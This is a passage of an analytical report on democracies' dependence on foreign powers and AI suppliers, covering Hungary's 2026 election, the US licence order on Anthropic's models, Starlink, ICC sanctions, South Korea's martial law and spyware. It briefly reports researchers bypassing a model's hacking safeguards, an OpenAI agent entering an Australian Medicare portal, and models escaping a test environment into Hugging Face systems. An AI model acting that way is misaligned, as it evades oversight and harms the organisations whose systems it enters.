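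In Hungary's parliamentary elections, candidates could still campaign freely, and international observers rated voting positively in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the main European election-monitoring office, describes an election in which voters had a genuine choice but contestants did not have a level playing field. The head of its mission said in OSCE PA's *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* (2026) that the rules did not "ensure a fair basis for contestants".

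#### Who helped whom

The United States openly supported Orbán. In November 2025 Trump gave Hungary a one-year exemption from sanctions on Russian energy. Vice-President JD Vance came to Budapest five days before the vote, appeared with Orbán at a large rally and attacked EU officials.

The evidence on Russia is less direct. Journalists reported covert plans to help Orbán and published leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials. Hispán mostly describes influence operations, such as fake accounts and AI-generated videos attacking TISZA, and describes no direct interference with the voting. Hungarian authorities dismissed the reports without an open investigation, so the scale of the Russian effort is still uncertain.

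Orbán's government claimed, without presenting public evidence, that the EU and Ukraine were working for the opposition. But it could point to a real provocation. In March, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy threatened to give Ukrainian soldiers the address of any EU leader who blocked a loan to Ukraine.

The EU also had economic leverage. It was withholding about €18 billion from Hungary over rule-of-law disputes, according to OSW's *Technocratic renewal* (2026), and TISZA's leader, Péter Magyar, promised to get the money released. A candidate who can offer voters renewed foreign funding has an advantage much like that of a patron's local ally. But the EU first suspended funds in 2022, before TISZA was a serious party, and its conditions concerned courts and corruption. Orbán could have met them himself, and in 2023 the European Commission released €10.2 billion after his government changed some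 rules on judges.

#### Why the incumbent lost

TISZA won 53.2 percent of the list vote and Fidesz 38.6 percent, on a record turnout of almost 80 percent. Orbán conceded the same night. The 14.6-point gap was far larger than Levin's estimate of the usual effect of a great power's help.

Hispán attributes Fidesz's defeat to high inflation, poor public services, a scandal over a presidential pardon and an opposition that united behind one party. Using AI did not prevent the defeat either. The party's Facebook account posted an AI-generated video in which a girl asks about her father, who is then shown being executed, apparently in Ukraine. Fidesz politicians posted more than their TISZA rivals overall but drew fewer reactions.

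The electoral system that Fidesz had built then gave TISZA 141 of 199 seats for 53 percent of the vote, enough to change the constitution. The size of this majority was partly luck. With a narrow one, Fidesz might have kept control despite losing the election. Its appointees filled the budget council, which could have vetoed Magyar's budget, and a veto might have led to the dissolution of parliament.

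#### Repairing institutions with the same tools

Magyar's government ended the state of emergency in May and limited prime ministers to eight years in office. In July, with Fidesz absent, parliament passed a much larger amendment by 139 votes to 6, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. The amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok before his term ended. Gizińska writes in *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* that it also restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which forced out four of the fifteen, and barred anyone with twelve years in parliament from standing again. The last rule will exclude many Fidesz members but hardly any from TISZA, almost all of whom are new to parliament.

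Other parts of the amendment strengthen checks on the government. For instance, the constitutional court can again review budget and tax laws, and its judges choose their own president. But Human Rights Watch said the changes recalled the Fidesz era. András Baka, a former head of the supreme court whom Orbán's government removed before his term ended, defended them. He argues in Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar* that such extraordinary measures would be wrong under the rule of law, but that Hungary had become a captured state. TISZA later nominated him to replace Sulyok, so he is a less independent witness than he first appeared.

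Sulyok's removal was not among the European Commission's conditions for releasing funds, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rewolucja na Węgrzech. Ale jednej rzeczy Magyar nie zmienia*. Any risk this posed to Hungary's institutions therefore came from a domestic majority acting on a campaign promise rather than from the EU. Many Hungarians support the wider effort, though Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, reports that analysts warn of a backlash.

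After voters removed Orbán, Hungary's foreign policy changed only partly, and the dependence on Russia and China that he had built up remained. Gizińska finds that Magyar stopped routinely blocking EU decisions on Ukraine, but continued to import Russian energy and kept the large Chinese factories.

### When pressure rallies voters

| Case | Policy conceded | Change of government | Institutions | Rally |
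|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Nothing on the trial | No | Courts held firm, but the loser rejects the 2026 result | Higher approval for Lula in 2025 |
| Denmark and Greenland | Wider American military rights | In Greenland, 2025 | No clear damage | Broad coalition in Greenland |
| Australia | Softer tone, trade complaints suspended | 2022 | No clear damage | Much more distrust of China |
| Lithuania | Office name kept, closer ties sought | 2024 | No clear damage | None |
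| Hungary | Closer cooperation with the EU | 2026 | Badly weakened before the vote, repairs disputed | Orbán's attempt failed |

When people in these countries rallied, they mostly rallied behind a leader or against the foreign power rather than behind democratic institutions. In Datafolha polls, about half of Brazilian respondents wanted Jair Bolsonaro jailed, both in the spring of 2025 and just before his conviction in September. American pressure seems to have made Lula more popular without persuading many more people that the court was right.

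Lithuania's government most clearly failed to win public support. In a survey for its foreign ministry in early 2022, 13 percent approved of the government's China policy and about 60 percent disapproved. Lithuanians could blame their own ministers for choosing to quarrel with China. Brazilians, by contrast, had a written demand from a foreign president, and Bolsonaro's son Eduardo had publicly lobbied in Washington for sanctions. Australia's case fell between the two, but China's list of grievances made its aims hard to deny. In Lowy Institute polls, the share of Australians who trusted China to act responsibly fell from 52 percent in 2018 to 16 percent in 2021.

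Orbán's campaign suggests that a government cannot create this reaction just by claiming there is a foreign threat. Fidesz told voters for months that Brussels and Kyiv were trying to choose their government, and still lost badly. People seem to respond when the threat is public, when they can see who made it, and when they don't think their own government provoked it. Five cases can only suggest this pattern, but it fits the earlier argument that a careful patron would avoid open threats.

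### Whether other suppliers would make resistance affordable

Three of these countries lost less by resisting than it appeared, because their exporters could sell elsewhere. Brazil's exports to the United States fell by about 7 percent in 2025, but its total exports reached a record of almost $350 billion. When China stopped buying Australian coal, it had to buy more from other countries, whose usual customers then needed coal that Australian mines could supply.

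That reshuffling depends on goods being interchangeable. Barley is nearly the same wherever it grows, so its farmers recovered quickly. Winemakers took longer because they had built their business around one market. With AI, an open-weight model would be good enough for routine office work, but a substitute would be harder to find for work that needs a frontier model.

A more basic difference is that Brazil, Australia and Lithuania lost a buyer, whereas a country cut off from AI would lose a supplier. An exporter that loses a buyer still has its coal, but a ministry whose supplier withdraws a digital service may have nothing to work with the next morning. Even if it could fall back on an open-weight model, it would need chips to run it. Chips are scarce, unlike barley, because the American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power can use or rent out almost everything they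 have. A country shut out of their data centres would have to compete for the small remainder.

An AI cut-off may also do less harm to the country imposing it than trade restrictions do. Trump's tariffs made Americans pay more for Brazilian coffee, and China ran short of electricity in 2021 while cargoes of Australian coal sat in its ports. An American AI cut-off would not give voters a similar price rise to complain about. It would take revenue from American companies, but they could sell the same capacity to other customers if demand for computing power exceeded supply.

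## How foreign states and firms have controlled AI, cloud and military services

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two of the world's most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The American company Anthropic, which had released the models three days earlier, then switched them off for everyone.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit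 one.

Accounts of the order differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an instruction to suspend all access by foreign nationals. But *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any destination or "foreign person". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

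Legally, the order required a licence for foreigners' access. Anthropic had no licence when the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, so in practice Anthropic had to stop foreigners' access at once.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic cut Americans off too because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

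Anthropic's older models stayed available. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), in the Estonian magazine Arvutimaailm, reports that new sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to another model, while software that called Fable 5 directly stopped working. Few organisations can have depended on a model that was three days old, so losing one that a government had used for years would probably do more harm.

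Because of how Anthropic's systems worked, American users also lost the models for 18 days, so this cut-off did more harm in the United States than one limited to foreign users would have. If AI companies learn to check nationality, a future order could spare Americans, and Washington would have less reason to lift it quickly.

#### Legal authority and recourse

Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

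Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar objection. A user sees the model's answers but not its parameters or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology. The government might reply that rivals can train their own models on the answers, but the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

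These arguments did little to help foreign customers in practice. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the United States on 23 June, claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5. The department lifted the controls a week later, after talks with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) describes alarm among European businesses that a foreign government could cut them off without warning or appeal.

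American legislators were not much better placed. Four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, including who would decide on restoring access and by what criteria (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked for answers by 26 June but, as individual members, could not compel them.

### How access came back

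On 26 June, in a new letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Anthropic describes them as American.

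Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. But Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's other partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept some influence over which foreign partners got Mythos 5 after withdrawing the formal order.

In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for its tests. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Customers in allied countries got back a slightly more restrictive product, on terms their governments had no part in setting.

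Anthropic argues that the danger was small because every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order did little to hinder attackers.

### What allied governments said and did

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Donald Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the episode raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips.

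The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions, but objected to treating Europe like any other foreign customer. The EU had not received an exemption from the restrictions on models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, notes that the timing was awkward because the EU had been preparing to join an American-led alliance on supply chains for AI chips and minerals.

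Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France from 15 to 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off (Newsday, 2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

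Outside government, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts called for the restrictions to end (German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). Allied governments may have helped shorten the cut-off, but Anthropic attributes its end to the review of the Amazon report and the improved safeguards.

None of these accounts describes the United States demanding anything from its allies in exchange for access. Fortune suggests that the order may have had more to do with the Trump administration's hostility to Anthropic than with foreign users. So although the episode is strong evidence that the American government can cut allies off, it is weak evidence that the government will do so to change their policies.

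*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft not yet peer reviewed, compares frontier AI to satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States might deny it the GPS signal. The comparison helps explain why allies want an alternative, but it is less encouraging about whether they can have one, because a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more and a frontier model may fall behind within months.

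### The limits on GPT-5.6

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes these partners as government-approved. OpenAI said it had shared the list of participants with the government, so it is unclear how much say officials had over it. The company called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default.

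OpenAI made the decision at the government's request, not under an export order. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for the government and AI companies to cooperate on releasing frontier models. Foreign customers who wanted GPT-5.6 may have had even less recourse than Fable 5's users, because a court can strike down an export order but can't easily review a company's voluntary compliance with a government request.

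### Starlink near Crimea

A company's owner can also decide to refuse a service. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Ukraine steered them through Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and they lost their connection near the coast.

In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk later added that American sanctions barred the service in Crimea, but that he would have activated it if the president had ordered him to.

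By Musk's account, the decision rested partly on his own judgement and partly on American law. Ukraine could only appeal to him, since SpaceX had not promised coverage in Crimea. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Musk also ordered a cut in coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive that same autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service, which gave SpaceX a customer it had more reason to satisfy but also gave Washington more control.

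### Satellite images of two wars

During the 2026 war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs delayed and then indefinitely withheld satellite images of the region after a request from the US government. American law lets officials restrict, on national security grounds, what licensed satellite operators collect or sell, but Planet Labs said it was complying with a request.

News organisations and researchers had used such images to check what armies said they had hit. They could still try European or Chinese suppliers, or use the EU's free Sentinel-2 images, which are too coarse to show most damage to individual buildings. The restriction made independent reporting harder in every democracy where people followed the war, including the United States, but it didn't stop anyone from publishing.

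The US government had restricted images much more selectively in March 2025. After a public quarrel between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the government paused military aid and intelligence sharing. Maxar, an imagery company, confirmed that the government also suspended Ukrainian accounts in a US programme that supplied commercial satellite images. The United States controlled the programme, so Ukraine had no contract to enforce against Maxar. Within days Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both aid and intelligence sharing.

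Withholding the images from Ukraine is a much clearer example of pressure than the Anthropic order, because access returned once Ukraine agreed to something. But the United States had also withdrawn weapons and intelligence, so nobody can say how much the loss of the images contributed to Ukraine's decision.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official sanctioned. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

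Both accounts can be true. Microsoft acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that ended with the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, while the court as a whole kept its Microsoft services. It is unclear whether Microsoft decided to disconnect Khan or the court did so to protect everyone else's access. In either case, the US government had threatened penalties for serving him.

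People under American sanctions can ask the Treasury to remove them from its list, which means appealing to the government that put them there. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. He urged the EU to use a law that can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions. In 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. This would make the court less dependent on Microsoft, but it would not help a judge whose bank card runs on an American network.

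### What host states control

Keeping data centres on national territory gives less protection from this kind of pressure than some governments hope, because the company that runs the centres may have to obey another country's law.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French consent. He answered under oath that he could not, though he said such a transfer had never happened. Host states are exposed to other countries' laws as well. A Canadian court has ordered the French company OVHcloud to hand over data stored on servers outside Canada to police.

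A host country also doesn't control an AI model just because the servers running it are within its borders. A company can encrypt the model's parameters and release the keys only to machines running software it has approved. A government that seized the data centre might then be unable to copy the model or keep it running. The licence requirement of 12 June applied to transfers within foreign countries as well as exports to them, so serving Fable 5 from a data centre in Paris would not have exempted its French users.

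A state that hosts a foreign-owned data centre can stop it from serving anyone else. This gives the state bargaining power if the owner has few alternative sites, but it doesn't help a ministry that needs the model immediately.

Hosting data centres can also make a country a military target. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks and payment services in the region had outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere. Neither Gulf state is a democracy, but a democratic host near a war would face the same risk. A parliament might require public records to stay in the country to protect them from foreign courts, but that rule would also prevent officials from moving them to safety abroad.

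Shortly before the Russian invasion of February 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed government data to move to foreign cloud services, and Amazon helped to copy tax, property and other records abroad. Storing copies there protected the records from Russian missiles, but it also made Ukraine dependent on an American company for one more service that the company could withdraw.

### The Medicare portal and Australia's parliament

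An AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI notified the Australian government late. A parliamentary hearing took up the incident in October 2026. Parliament had to find out what a foreign company's AI had done in an Australian system, rather than deal with the company withdrawing a service.

Australian parliamentary committees can summon people in the country and demand documents. Either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison for a person or a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Parliament has no practical way to enforce a summons in California. It can compel ministers, officials and a company's Australian staff to answer, but it needs the company's cooperation to question foreign executives and engineers or obtain the records of what an agent did.

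Late notice of an incident weakens even the powers parliament has, since members can't question a minister about something the minister hasn't heard of. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal data they hold, but this works poorly if an organisation doesn't know that someone else's agent has accessed the data.

Other legislatures have faced the same limit. In 2018 members of nine parliaments questioned Facebook in London, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to come. British members obtained some of Facebook's internal emails only because an American businessman who was suing the company had brought them to London, where parliament could threaten to punish him. The French Senate likewise got a sworn answer from Microsoft because Carniaux worked in France.

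Rules on AI may also do little to help if they apply only to products that companies sell. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They blame OpenAI's failure to contain the models, and argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and not enough to how companies deploy their models. A dependent state has even less access to a foreign company's test environment than the company's own government does.

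A parliamentary hearing can still be useful when parliament cannot compel a company to testify. OpenAI has reason to cooperate with a government that might buy or restrict its services, and what it tells parliament becomes public. In such a case, Australia's leverage comes more from being a customer than from the law of contempt.

### Whether anyone used access to change a democracy's institutions

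| Service | Who restricted it | Authority | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department, and Anthropic for American users | Export control law | Lobby, sue in the United States or use an older model |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | OpenAI | Government request | Wait or use another model |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Musk | His own discretion, and sanctions by his account | Appeal to Musk |
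| Images for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | Control of its own programme | Negotiate or find other suppliers |
| Planet Labs' images, 2026 | Planet Labs | Government request | Find other suppliers |
| Khan's email, 2025 | Microsoft or the court, after US sanctions | Sanctions order | Petition the Treasury or change provider |

Users in all these cases could not quickly make the supplier or its government restore the service, so they depended on persuasion or a substitute. But none of the restrictions led a democracy to cancel an election, weaken a court or give its leader new powers, and most had some other purpose.

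Ukraine in 2025 is the closest example of foreign pressure over elections. In February Trump called Zelenskyy a dictator without elections, and American officials wanted Ukraine to hold a vote, although its law forbids elections under martial law. Ukraine's parliament responded by affirming that Zelenskyy was the legitimate president and that elections should wait for peace. About a week later, the United States cut off Ukraine's access to intelligence and images. It restored access in return for Ukraine's agreement to a ceasefire, not an election, so the case is better evidence that pressure changed Ukraine's war policy than that it changed its institutions.

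The sanctions on the International Criminal Court were a direct attempt to influence judges and prosecutors. The court is an international body, not part of any democracy, but the United States used the same kind of sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge in charge of Jair Bolsonaro's trial. The sanctions made life difficult for individual judges but do not appear to have changed their rulings. In July 2025 the international court rejected Israel's request to withdraw the warrant for Netanyahu, and Brazil's court later convicted Bolsonaro.

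This record covers only a few years, and the AI services in it were new or had adequate substitutes. It also leaves out private threats, which both sides would have reason to hide.

The letter of 26 June is probably the most relevant precedent for a democracy's institutions, even though it concerned American organisations. If the US government drew up similar lists of approved users for allied countries, a country's security service might get a powerful model before its parliament or courts did.

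## How governments have used force, surveillance and data-centre deals at home

A leader who used AI against opponents at home would at first work through the soldiers, police and officials already in place. South Korea has the most detailed recent record of how such people behave, because its courts have spent two years examining a failed self-coup.

### South Korea's night of martial law

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative facing an opposition majority in the National Assembly, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. His decree banned the activities of parliament, local councils and political parties. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members can require the president to lift martial law, so Yoon had to keep the number voting to lift it below 151.

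According to the Constitutional Court's ruling (The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*), Yoon phoned the national police chief six times, and police sealed off the Assembly. Soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to get into the main building. The former head of the Special Warfare Command testified that Yoon told him over a secure phone to break down the door if necessary and drag members out (The Asia Business Daily's *Kwak Jonggeun Testifies in Yoon's Insurrection Trial*). Other soldiers entered the election commission, took staff members' phones and photographed its computer system.

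Thousands of people blocked military vehicles and helped Assembly members climb over the walls (Amnesty International, *A 6-hour lesson from Korea*, 2025). At 01:02 the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law (Washington Examiner, *Former South Korean President Yoon sentenced to life in prison*). Eighteen of those votes came from President Yoon's own party. He gave way before dawn, about six hours after his declaration. The vote alone did not guarantee that he would comply, as a South Korean president had ignored a similar resolution in 1952 (ICONnect, *Testing Democratic Resilience*).

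#### Who refused and who complied

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several officials who resisted orders. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused three times to let the helicopters through because nobody would clearly tell him their purpose. His refusals delayed them by about 40 minutes. Seven military lawyers objected to searching the election commission's servers. Another lawyer advised the army's First Corps that its orders were illegal, and it sent no troops, although other corps did. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored Yoon's order to help with arrests.

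Many others complied. The police chief would not arrest Assembly members, but he sent officers to the Assembly. The defence ministry said it had investigated about 860 officers and identified about 180 personnel as involved, according to Bernama's *About 180 military personnel linked to Yoon's martial law bid* (2026). The Asia Business Daily reports that a government-wide inquiry concluded senior civil servants had mostly either carried out unlawful orders or stood by. The justice minister called in the official who handled exit bans and had the prison service check how many people it could hold, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026).

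It isn't always clear who refused orders. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told his troops not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly, and in September 2025 the defence ministry commended him and ten other service members for upholding democracy. In August 2026 a new team of special prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection, although an earlier prosecutor had judged his conduct passive or a refusal. The new team says he told his troops to carry blank ammunition and batons, and did not withdraw them at once when his commander ordered him to remove Assembly members (The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*).

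Officers facing prosecution have good reason to claim they resisted when they were only confused. The Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, a finding that did not require it to determine each officer's motives.

#### The rulings so far

All eight sitting justices of the Constitutional Court voted to remove Yoon in April 2025, two more than the six required (Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It held that his decisive act was sending troops to stop the Assembly from working, and that declaring martial law unlawfully is not in itself insurrection (Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026)).

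In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence for Yoon, his first to become final, for offences that included using presidential security forces to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 19 November, the same court found for the first time that the martial law was an act of insurrection. A dissenting justice called it a self-coup (최, *대법, 12·3 계엄 첫 '내란행위' 판단…"국회 권능 정지 시도*, 2026).

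That November ruling partly favoured Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo. The court ordered a retrial of Han because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to subvert the constitution when he proposed a cabinet meeting before Yoon declared martial law (The Straits Times' *South Korea court orders retrial of ex-PM Han in martial law case*). The majority thought the meeting was little more than a formality and could not have restrained Yoon, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*.

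Yoon still has appeals under way. He received a separate 30-year sentence for sending drones over North Korea to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law, and an appeals court cut it to 23 years on 4 December 2026 (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)). The appeal ruling on his life sentence is due on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). The leader of Yoon's party has endorsed his reasons for declaring martial law, so the courts have rejected the declaration more firmly than politicians as a group have.

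#### What automation would have changed

Yoon's attempt did not depend on AI. It failed partly because he ran out of time, and automated forces would have helped him most by acting faster. Members needed two hours and 35 minutes to gather and vote. Armed robots that reached the chamber in the first hour, and would injure people in the way, could probably have stopped them. That scenario is close to the AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes, but it would have required technology far beyond what the South Korean army had.

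The airspace refusal is a less obvious case. Colonel Kim was applying a rule that a flight must state its purpose. Software could apply the same rule, and a general could not intimidate it. But if the president's office could override the software, the delay might have lasted seconds. The important design choice is who can override the system, and a government could get that wrong even with simple technology.

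Yoon also wanted the intelligence service to help find politicians. A system that combined phone records with street cameras might have found them without the deputy head's cooperation. But an AI legal adviser might have objected just as human lawyers did, since the orders were plainly unlawful. The First Corps lawyer succeeded because her commanders listened to her.

Most senior officials did not resist, so automating the ministries would have removed little resistance. Refusals in a few military posts mattered much more than the general attitude of the civil service. This evidence comes from one night in one country, but it suggests that replacing a handful of people could be more dangerous than replacing thousands of clerks.

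Automation could have made parliament's vote against Yoon easier to ignore, though it would not have stopped the opposition from winning its majority or members of his own party from voting against him. The courts were similarly vulnerable because they needed police to arrest Yoon, and his guards held the police off. South Korea's defence ministry is considering rules that would let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them (Hwang, 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*). Such rules would protect parliament only where a soldier still had to carry out the order.

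### Spyware in Poland, Hungary and Greece

Spyware is a less visible way for governments to use their power against opponents. It lets an operator copy a phone's messages and switch on its microphone without the owner noticing.

In 2017, Poland's anti-corruption bureau bought Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, with 25 million złoty from a justice ministry fund for victims of crime. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that a Pegasus operator hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his messages. A committee of the Polish Senate, which the opposition controlled, concluded in 2023 that the 2019 election had been unfair. Nobody can show that the hacking decided the result, since the governing party, Law and Justice, won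 by about 16 points.

Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, and the next government's prosecutor general reported that the state had used Pegasus spyware against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of them may have been legitimate suspects. Judges had approved surveillance requests, sometimes without knowing which tool the agencies would use. Prosecutors later accused a former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, of misusing the fund for crime victims, including to buy Pegasus. He denies wrongdoing, and in January 2026 he announced that Orbán's government in Hungary had given him asylum. The Constitutional Tribunal, filled with judges chosen by Law and Justice, had ruled against parliament's Pegasus inquiry. The inquiry continued anyway, which brought some accountability but also another dispute over which courts to obey.

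Hungary used Pegasus too. In 2021, Amnesty International's forensic tests found it on the phones of two investigative journalists, Szabolcs Panyi and András Szabó. A senior Fidesz politician admitted that the interior ministry had bought the software. The data protection authority then found nothing unlawful in the cases it examined, and prosecutors closed their investigation in 2022. Both may have read the law correctly, because it let the justice minister approve surveillance on national security grounds without a judge. The European Court of Human Rights had already found in 2016 that this gave people too little protection.

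Predator, the spyware used in Greece, was sold by a group of companies called Intellexa. Its known targets there include the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and Nikos Androulakis, who was about to become leader of the socialist party, Pasok. The attempt on Androulakis's phone failed, but the national intelligence service was also tapping his calls by conventional means. The prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, called that tap legal but wrong, and denied that the state used Predator. The head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief of staff resigned in 2022.

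Greece's data protection authority identified at least 87 people who had received messages meant to install Predator spyware, but a Supreme Court prosecutor found in 2024 that no state agency was involved. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people connected with the spyware, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, but suspended their sentences pending appeal. No official has been convicted of ordering the attacks. In 2024 Greece's highest administrative court restored one safeguard by striking down a 2021 ban on telling people that the intelligence service had watched them for national security reasons.

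NSO needs the Israeli government's permission for each export, so a foreign state had a say in whether Poland and Hungary got its Pegasus spyware. NSO told a European Parliament inquiry that it had ended contracts with two EU countries, widely believed to be Poland and Hungary. It ended them after the abuses became public. Foreign control over supply protected the governments' opponents late, if at all, which is a discouraging precedent for relying on AI suppliers to restrain their customers.

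These three countries are probably not the only offenders. Researchers found the spyware because targets had their phones tested, journalists could publish the results and independent bodies could follow them up. Better-hidden surveillance, or surveillance of people whose phones nobody thought to test, would be missing from the record.

Advanced AI would change the scale of surveillance more than its methods. An agency that copies everything from 578 phones still needs people to read the material, and language models could do much of that reading. Models that find software flaws could also make new spyware cheaper to develop, so a government might no longer need a company like NSO.

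### Facial recognition at banned assemblies

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law banning assemblies that breached the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children. The law passed within a day of its introduction, and its main target was Budapest Pride. Attendees risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them. Earlier rules had limited the technology to more serious offences.

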